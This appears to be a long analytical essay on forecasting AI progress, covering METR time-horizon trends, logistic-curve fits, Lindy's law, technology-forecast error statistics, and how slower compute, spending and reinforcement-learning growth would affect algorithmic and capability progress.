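At a hundredth of its ceiling, the curve grows 1% slower than an exponential. At a tenth, it grows 10% slower, which would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 146. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate was 107 to 161 days, so a trend already at a tenth of its ceiling would be very hard to tell from one with no ceiling.

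After that, the curve slows quickly. With the same initial doubling time, it takes about 14 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half. By then its growth rate is half what it was at the start. The level has risen fivefold over those 14 months, while an exponential would have risen ninefold.

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its chart because it has seen no slowing, and because with data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

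*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. One of the accelerating curves reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, respectively. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either. The dates appear to count all 730 or so hours in a month, so the one-month target is about two doublings longer than a work-month. The ranges around the dates are too narrow, according to the post, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of human working time as exact.

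### A bend that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in METR's time horizons was already slowing. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

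A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. If GPT-5 was on the curve, its horizon was more than half the ceiling, so the ceiling was below four and a half hours.

The team also built a model in which a system's horizon depends on the quality of the base language model multiplied by a factor for "reasoning", the extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Each of these two parts follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

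When several technologies multiply each other's effects, their combined growth can look exponential even though each one levels off, as long as a new one takes over in time. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will stall unless researchers find another advance as large as reasoning. They say the data can't show whether researchers will find one.

The single curve failed on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart at about 12 hours. METR's newer tasks gave recent models higher scores than the older tasks the team had used, but that explains only part of the difference. The two-part model lasted a little longer because it followed METR's old trend until July. But extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about seven hours for July, which Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues still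 described the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. Nothing in the record resembles a plateau, although METR's trouble measuring long tasks rules out a precise estimate for the summer.

Part of the problem was how Ge and colleagues fitted the single curve. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the horizon's logarithm. GPT-4's entire horizon was about four minutes, so missing it completely would add less to the total error than missing GPT-5's by 5%. The fit therefore depended on a handful of models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in roughly a straight line. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair because the two fits had different aims and neither was tested on new data.

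They presented their work as a plausible alternative and said continued exponential growth was also plausible. A later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats the Wharton forecast as the worst of several premature predictions that a trend would level off. He also cites solar power. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly installations levelling off, but they kept growing. The agency calls these projections scenarios, not forecasts, but anyone who planned around them would have underestimated installations year after year. Alexander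 gives a similar account of United Nations projections of falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the fall slowing before it did.

For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that there is nothing special about the present moment. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the first half, with at least as much time left as has already passed. For a trend that is T years old:

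chance that it ends within x more years = x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The median expectation is then that it will last seven more years, and the chance that it will end within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The chance that the trend ends within two years is about one in eight if it began with the deep-learning boom of 2012, but one in two if it began with the faster progress of 2024. Alexander's wording favours the later date, because he counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI's two straight lines imply a recent change.

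Forecasters can also apply the rule to the doubling times in the table. The 89-day rate is about two years old and would need to last another 1.8 years to produce a work-year horizon. The formula gives it a 53% chance of lasting that long. The 196-day rate is seven years old and would need another 4.0 years, which gives it a 64% chance. These figures are not the chances of reaching a work-year horizon by those dates, because a trend can also "end" in this sense by speeding up.

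Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and agrees that understanding the process is better. An engineer could have estimated where the airspeed record would stop from the limits of the last type of engine. Forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress. If OpenAI's research compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, for example, it would be more than 4,000 times as large after seven years. Forecasters have evidence about whether anyone could build and pay for that much, and this evidence should count for more than the age of the trend.

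Arguments from known limits have also failed. In 2023, Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* described a limit set by computer memory. Over 20 years, chips had become 90,000 times faster at arithmetic, but the speed at which memory could supply them with data had risen only 30-fold. If that continued, and developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double, the computing power they could use for training would grow no more than threefold by 2030. OpenAI's total computing power grew by more than that in an average year. The article had also listed ways round the limit that it said might restore much faster growth, including stacked memory chips and training methods that fetch data less often. A limit is useful to a forecaster only with an estimate of when it will take effect and how hard it would be for engineers to get round.

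### What 53 other technologies show

Alexander picked his main examples because people had predicted too early that those trends would end. A fairer test would use many technologies and forecast each one using only data from before the forecast period. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* with the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data, and compared them with the actual costs.

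They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, it changes by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and projects it forward. If K is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the error h years ahead is:

error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes. With m = 6, roughly the span of METR's chart from 2019 to 2025, the variance is 1.17 K² one year ahead and 12 K² six years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows from 1.1 K to 3.5 K.

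Suppose that the same model describes time horizons and that the typical yearly shock is one doubling. The typical errors, in doublings, would then be:

| Yearly changes used | One year ahead | Six years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

An error of 3.5 doublings makes the horizon wrong by a factor of 11. At 196 days per doubling, it would shift a milestone's date by nearly two years in either direction.

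Real errors are likely to be larger. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years, which multiplies the expected squared error, relative to that estimate, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.7 for m = 6. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the squared errors were also about twice what the simple formula predicts, because years of unusually fast or slow improvement tended to cluster together. Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. The line Farmer and Lafond fitted to this relationship would give a shock of about 1.4 doublings a year for something improving as fast as time horizons have since 2019, although none of the 53 technologies in their data improved that fast.

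Their results favour the long window. Errors fell as they used more years of data, up to 16, the most they tested in detail. One would expect this if underlying rates were fairly stable, and it counts against discarding the years before 2024. But it doesn't settle which window to use for AI, where the evidence for a break in the trend is better than the evidence for a constant rate. A forecaster could reasonably give weight to both windows and accept the wide range of dates that results.

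Farmer and Lafond also checked whether simple extrapolation is too optimistic. They found no significant bias in either direction for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than predicted, although they had less data. The result deserves some caution, because they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no significant improvement over their whole recorded history. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, and those whose progress had stalled were more likely to be dropped.

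Knowing about inputs may do little to improve such forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares extrapolation over time with Wright's law, which links a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law and a time trend make the same prediction. A compute-based model of AI will likewise agree with an extrapolated trend while compute grows steadily, so their agreement adds little evidence for either. Their predictions should differ only when the growth rate of compute changes.

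## What happens to progress when its inputs grow more slowly?

Compute is unlikely to keep growing as fast as it has, because budgets are limited and larger data centres take longer to build. Whitfill and colleagues concluded that growth in time horizons would slow in proportion, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

Part of the predicted slowdown comes from what Whitfill and colleagues assume about how researchers find better algorithms. Their prediction may seem too pessimistic, because researchers would presumably keep finding better methods even if their employer bought fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising 3.5-fold a year regardless, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

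### From fewer experiments to slower algorithms

To link experiments to better algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues use an equation that economists developed for the production of ideas:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency A rises, E is the computing power used for experiments, and k is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how a developer might divide its compute between customers and research, sets λ to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

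The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^b

If b is 1 and experiments stay at the same scale, every doubling of efficiency halves its growth rate. Computer chips have also become harder to improve. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

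For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ and A^b have to grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore:

growth rate of A = (λ/b) × growth rate of E

If efficiency is growing faster than this, A^b outpaces E^λ and growth slows down. If it is growing more slowly, growth picks up.

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep steady shares of total research compute, so that both grow at the same rate. Putting the long-run result into their equation for time horizons gives:

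growth rate of Y = (percentage rise in Y per 1% rise in C) × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of compute

Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew steadily until 2025, so the product of the two factors in front of the growth rate of compute must have been constant. As long as it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the first factor at 0.454, so 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%.

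The equation for A includes experiments but not the researchers who run them. Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, using the 1.6-fold yearly growth of OpenAI's staff. With this change, halving compute growth while hiring continues slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

### How long the old pace lingers

Efficiency does not drop to its new growth rate on the day compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues set this transition aside because its half-life is "on the order of months" while inputs grow as fast as they do now, and they expect it to be only slightly longer after a slowdown. But the speed of the adjustment depends on how fast compute grows. If T is the doubling time of efficiency and g is the new growth rate of experimental compute, the equation for A implies:

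dT/dt = b ln 2 − λgT

T settles at the value that makes the right side of the equation zero. Its distance from that value halves every ln 2 / (λg) years, so a large cut in g makes the adjustment take much longer.

Some round numbers illustrate this, though they are not a forecast. Suppose that compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes similar factors, 4.1 and 2.83, from earlier work. The equations use the natural logarithms of 4 and 3, which are 1.39 and 1.10, so λ/b is 0.79. With b = 1, the half-life at the old pace is under eight months, in line with what Whitfill and colleagues say.

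Now suppose that the growth of compute drops to 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency growth eventually falls to about 1.4-fold a year, but the half-life becomes 2.2 years. The last column below uses the estimate of 0.454:

| Time since the slowdown | Efficiency (start = 1) | Yearly growth of efficiency at that moment | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1 | 3.0-fold | 7 months |
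| Just after | 1 | 3.0-fold | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 1.9-fold | 17 months |
| 2 years | 4.1 | 1.7-fold | 20 months |
| 5 years | 14.6 | 1.5-fold | 23 months |
| Long run | keeps rising | 1.4-fold | 25 months |

The doubling time of the horizon first rises from 7 months to 12, because growth in training compute slows immediately. It then rises to 25 months as algorithmic progress slows too. A forecaster who measured the trend soon after the slowdown began and assumed it would continue would overestimate the later rate of progress by a factor of two.

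A forecast that skips the transition, as Whitfill and colleagues' does, would be too pessimistic. Because efficiency growth fades gradually, efficiency ends up about 3.4 times higher than if growth had fallen to 1.4-fold at once. That factor is the old growth rate divided by the new one (1.10 / 0.32). At the new, slower pace, the extra efficiency equals about 20 months of progress in time horizons, so every distant milestone arrives that much earlier than a forecast without the transition would suggest.

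The historical trend doesn't show how large this cushion is, because steady growth reveals only the ratio λ/b, not b itself. With the same growth rates and b = 0.5, the half-life after the slowdown would be 4.3 years, and efficiency would end up nearly 12 times as high as on the path without a transition. With b = 2, the half-life would be 13 months, and efficiency would end up only 1.8 times as high.

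### If compute stops growing

The same equation can describe a complete freeze, in which developers replace worn-out chips but add no more. If E is constant and b = 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year instead of by the same percentage. Starting from threefold yearly growth, its level after t years is:

efficiency = 1 + 1.1t

Efficiency doubles in the first year, reaches 6.5 times its starting level after five years and 12 times after ten. At the old rate, it would have risen 243-fold in five years. So in this model progress continues after a freeze on compute, but most of the growth rate disappears within a few years.

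Growth in time horizons would slow even more sharply, since training compute would be frozen too. A 12-hour horizon would take a little over three years to reach 24 hours and another 15 years to reach 48 hours. These figures also depend on b. After five years of frozen compute, efficiency would have risen 14-fold with b = 0.5 but only 3.5-fold with b = 2.

### A test on two families of models

The model requires time horizons to follow a power law in effective compute. If they do, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for AI models built with the same algorithms, and the lines for different algorithms should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which includes several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

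They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For other comparisons, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They fitted a single slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906).

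The points level off for the largest models, which would mean that extra compute improves performance less and less. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how Meta trained Llama. Meta used the same text for the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the largest had little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this using a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" research, which relates a model's performance to its size and amount of training data. The correction raised R² to 0.949.

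A curve that allowed for the remaining flattening fitted slightly better still, at 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, and it covers only half of the model. Comparing large and small versions of Llama shows what training compute does when algorithms stay the same, but the test didn't vary experimental compute to measure its effect on algorithms. The claim that algorithmic progress slows in proportion still rests on the ideas equation and on one period in which everything grew steadily.

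Their estimate of 3.5-fold yearly growth in efficiency comes from the same slope and is uncertain for the same reason, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Other methods give similar central figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a team including Gundlach, which imply growth of roughly three- to fourfold a year.

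### The dates that follow from OpenAI's plans

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computing each dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 pace. On these projections, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

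In one forecast, slower compute growth delays the point at which AI systems can complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. It delays 80% reliability on the same tasks by seven years. The second delay is longer because the milestone is further away, so more of the remaining progress happens at the slower rate. For example, if time horizons grow a third as fast from 2028, a milestone that was one year away at that point takes three years, a delay of two, while one that was four years away takes twelve, a delay of eight.

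The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra compute decline as the data suggest, even the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Their main forecasts therefore understate the delay if returns really are falling. Leaving out the transition has the opposite effect, but the illustration above suggests that this effect is smaller.

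The specific dates are already outdated, because OpenAI has since raised its spending plans and time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling behind the 2029 date. In the model, if OpenAI had twice the projected compute at every date from now on, with the same growth rate, the horizon would eventually be about 75% longer than projected but would grow no faster. To remove the delay altogether, OpenAI would have to keep its compute growing at the old rate.

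### What a compute-only model cannot show

Whitfill and colleagues state that their equation rules out runaway software progress, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Only experimental compute drives A, so even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would make no difference. This assumption would be about right if researchers already had more good ideas than they had chips to test them on. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether runaway progress will happen. Some expect software alone to produce several years of progress within one year, while others expect something to block the feedback loop.

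The predicted effect of a freeze on compute depends entirely on what is assumed about research productivity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that research becomes more productive as AI improves. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast once AI systems outperform top human experts as it did when they could only automate coding. If compute froze in that model, progress would speed up, because nothing in it makes ideas harder to find. Under the equation for A, progress would fade, though neither result comes from data on a real freeze.

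Recent evidence on acceleration also casts some doubt on strict proportionality between inputs and progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, though Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics point to the company's even faster-growing spending on compute.

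### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of the most important discoveries of the past decade grew with the size of the training run. The ideas equation instead treats a discovery as a permanent multiplier that is the same size at any scale of compute.

The team wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements, and measured how much more compute the older method needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older one, because the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances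 for methods they had not tested, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

They then compared the same methods at different scales. The biggest change was from LSTMs, the language models common before 2017, to Transformers, the design that nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The team extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023, where an early kind of Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

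A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data had a smaller effect of the same kind. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI favoured making models larger over giving them more data. The Chinchilla research later showed that developers should increase both equally. The two rules give similar results at the scale Kaplan's team studied, but at the scale developers had reached by 2023, the newer rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

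All the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain, and these two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have been developers getting more out of the Transformer as they trained it with more compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run today, the whole decade of algorithmic progress might be worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

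The measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison the measured rate of progress is zero.

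### What scale dependence does to a slowdown

If known algorithms get better as compute grows, part of algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how large that part could be, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth of compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. Had training runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the Transformer.

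Suppose half of the threefold yearly efficiency growth in the earlier illustration (half on a logarithmic scale) came from running known algorithms at larger scale. When compute growth drops to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth immediately falls to about twofold, whereas without this assumption it starts declining from threefold. The long-run rate is still 1.4-fold, because both halves are eventually proportional to compute growth. If compute were frozen completely, efficiency after five years would be 3.7 times its starting level instead of 6.5 times.

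A shortage of compute could also make new algorithms harder to find. A method that will eventually cut compute needs a hundredfold may look no better than the old one in a small experiment, and researchers might drop it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and concluded that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest ones. In the ideas equation, that would mean a higher λ, since losing experimental compute would reduce discoveries more.

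Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. One reader in the discussion of *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* argued that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, nobody can say what a third would do. Forethought similarly argues that if each new scale of compute makes a fresh set of algorithms worth using, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers could find at the next scale, even if compute then stayed constant. This is a good reason to widen a forecast's range but not much of a reason to raise its central estimate, because a third such change may not exist.

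These measurements are quite uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the result. Tuning LSTMs as carefully as developers have tuned Transformers might also narrow the gap between them. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain, while Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold gains that grow with scale. If those estimates are right, progress depends more on compute than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

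Their experiments also held the training data fixed, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. It is unclear how the benefit of better data changes with scale. Forethought mentions a paper in which filtering out poor data helped small training runs but hurt large ones. For the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, Forethought finds suggestive evidence that the gains depend on scale, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it, but no measurement of how the gains change with compute. Epoch's benchmark data don't settle the matter either, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few models at different scales to test for scale dependence.

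### How often developers reset the comparison

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (November 2026) considers whether AI systems could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers often judge this by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, so overestimating efficiency growth would make runaway progress look more likely than it is. Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of algorithmic progress but argues that the effect on AI companies' own figures is probably small.

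Davidson thinks companies compare each model with their methods from a few months or a year earlier, rather than with an LSTM from 2012. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

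On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the year's progress, compared with roughly half in Forethought's calculation for 2017 to 2025. A smaller correction makes sense because an annual comparison includes only one year's growth in compute. It also excludes the Transformer's growing advantage over older designs, since last year's methods already used Transformers.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the benefit of compute from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are both Transformers, so they credited the gains from scaling up a Transformer to compute rather than to algorithms. Their estimate of 3.5-fold a year should therefore contain less hidden compute growth than one that starts from LSTMs, although the interval around it is too wide to confirm this.

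A smaller correction doesn't mean a slowdown would do less harm. The benefit of running a known algorithm at larger scale counts as a return to compute when measured against last year's methods, but as algorithmic progress when measured against an old baseline. Developers lose that benefit either way when compute stops growing, and a forecast goes wrong only if it takes efficiency growth from one baseline and the benefit of compute from the other.

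Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check his guess. It would be useful to know how well this year's methods perform at last year's scale, which a developer could find out with one training run at a fraction of the cost of its newest model.

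## Which recent gains came from steps that cannot be repeated for long?

In 2002, Jones calculated how much American growth came from rising schooling and research effort, which can't rise forever. This calculation was more careful than his later, rough breakdown. US output per hour worked grew 2.0% a year between 1950 and 1993. Average schooling rose by about four years over that period. Based on wage studies, Jones assumed that each extra year makes a worker 7% more productive, so rising schooling contributed 0.63 of the 2.0 percentage points.

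Most of the rest came from new ideas. Jones counted the scientists and engineers doing research in five large rich economies, and found that their number grew 4.8% a year while total employment grew only 1.2%. The difference came from a rising share of workers doing research. In percentage points a year, his accounts are:

2.00 = 0.63 (schooling) + 0.97 (research share) + 0.32 (growing workforce) + 0.08 (other)

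Only the contribution from the growing workforce can last. Its size depends on how much adding researchers raises productivity, which Jones had to estimate. Across the values he considered plausible, this contribution accounted for between 3% and 20% of growth.

An early draft of the paper had the title "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth", but a forecaster can't tell from the growth accounts alone when a slowdown will come. That depends on how far each input is from its limit and how quickly it is getting there. Fewer than 1% of workers did research in 1993, so the share could keep rising at the same pace for more than 130 years before everyone was a researcher. Schooling reached its limit much sooner. The shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have been roughly flat since the 1990s, as Jones pointed out in 2021. Some inputs to AI have come most of the way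 to their limits within a few years.

### Spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. US output is about $32 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass a tenth of today's US output in less than three years and equal all of it in about 2033. The companies also invest abroad and in things other than AI, so US output isn't an exact ceiling, but this growth rate can't last into the 2030s.

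Slower growth in spending would have a large effect on training compute, which has grown about fourfold a year for the largest models. According to Epoch AI, training runs have become about 20% longer each year. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Spending has to supply the rest:

4 = 2.4 (spending) × 1.4 (cheaper computing) × 1.2 (longer runs)

The length of training runs is limited too. Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to spend more than a year training one model, because they will want to adopt better methods that appear in the meantime. If spending and run length both stopped growing, training compute would grow only by the remaining factor of 1.4 a year. A 4,000-fold increase would then take about 25 years, compared with about six at the old rate.

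This seems most likely to begin between about 2028 and 2030. If a leading training site costs $25 billion in 2026, a developer would need one costing about $145 billion in 2028 and $830 billion in 2030 to stay on trend. The 2030 figure is more than the four companies together planned to spend on everything in 2026. A developer could pay for that only if AI had become far more profitable. The third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), by a panel of 12 experts, found that AI was "not yet paying its way". It also found that investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

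For a while, leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and the top five developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's share doubled each year for two years, from 12.5% to 50%, its computing power would grow each year by twice the factor that the world's did. After that, its share could double only once more. Developers can also move computing power from experiments to their largest models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that most of their research computing goes to work other than final training runs.

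Some forecasts include such one-off gains. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as the one for the largest Llama 3.1 model, but only about 200 times as much power. Better chips account for a factor of four in the difference, longer runs for a factor of three, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic for a factor of two. Only the improvement in chips could continue at a similar pace after 2030.

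### Reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, did far better on mathematics and science tests than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement to a new method rather than a large increase in training compute.

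Developers could then expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it had started so small. Suppose its share of training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years, while the total grows fourfold a year:

| Year | Total training compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Growth of reinforcement learning compute that year | Growth of pre-training compute that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | – | – |
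| 1 | 4 | 7% | 28-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2 | 16 | 50% | 28-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 50% | 4-fold | 4-fold |

Compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold in the first two years, or about 28-fold a year. Once its share of total compute stops rising, it grows only as fast as the total. Growth in pre-training compute then speeds up again, which partly offsets this slowdown.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted such a slowdown in 2025. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and had trained it with ten times as much compute. That figure almost certainly covers only reinforcement learning. At that pace, the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs in perhaps a year. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart from July 2025 which suggests that xAI had already used as much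 compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point.

Ord also estimated how much the extra compute had improved performance. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, OpenAI's charts show that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times more compute to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to produce the same improvement. Ord found a similar slope for o3.

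Scores on these charts rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. On Ord's slope, 28-fold yearly growth in compute would add about 24 points a year to the AIME score, and fourfold growth would add about 10. A sevenfold drop in the growth factor would therefore cut the yearly gain from reinforcement learning by nearly 60%.

Each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also adds much more to the total compute used for training. In an illustration by Ord, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected increases of 10 or 100 times to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which reinforcement learning would no longer produce gains for little extra compute.

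Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had read his slopes from only a few data points. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the cost. In a comparison of training methods at much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the leading developers have made a similar improvement, Ord's figures are too pessimistic. But doubling the slope would double the yearly gain both before and after the share stops rising, so the gain would still fall by nearly 60%. To avoid a slowdown, developers would have to keep finding better methods.

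The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning might also settle above 50%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with total compute. This finding relies on predictions for models that nobody has trained. Even if it is right, a share of 50% can double only once, to 100%.

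Smaller developers may have more room to increase spending on reinforcement learning. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on it for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash version, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). During this training, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Both improved steadily as spending rose. These sums are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that the largest training runs cost, but a company catching up with the leaders can make cheap gains that the leaders have already made.

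### Higher cost per task

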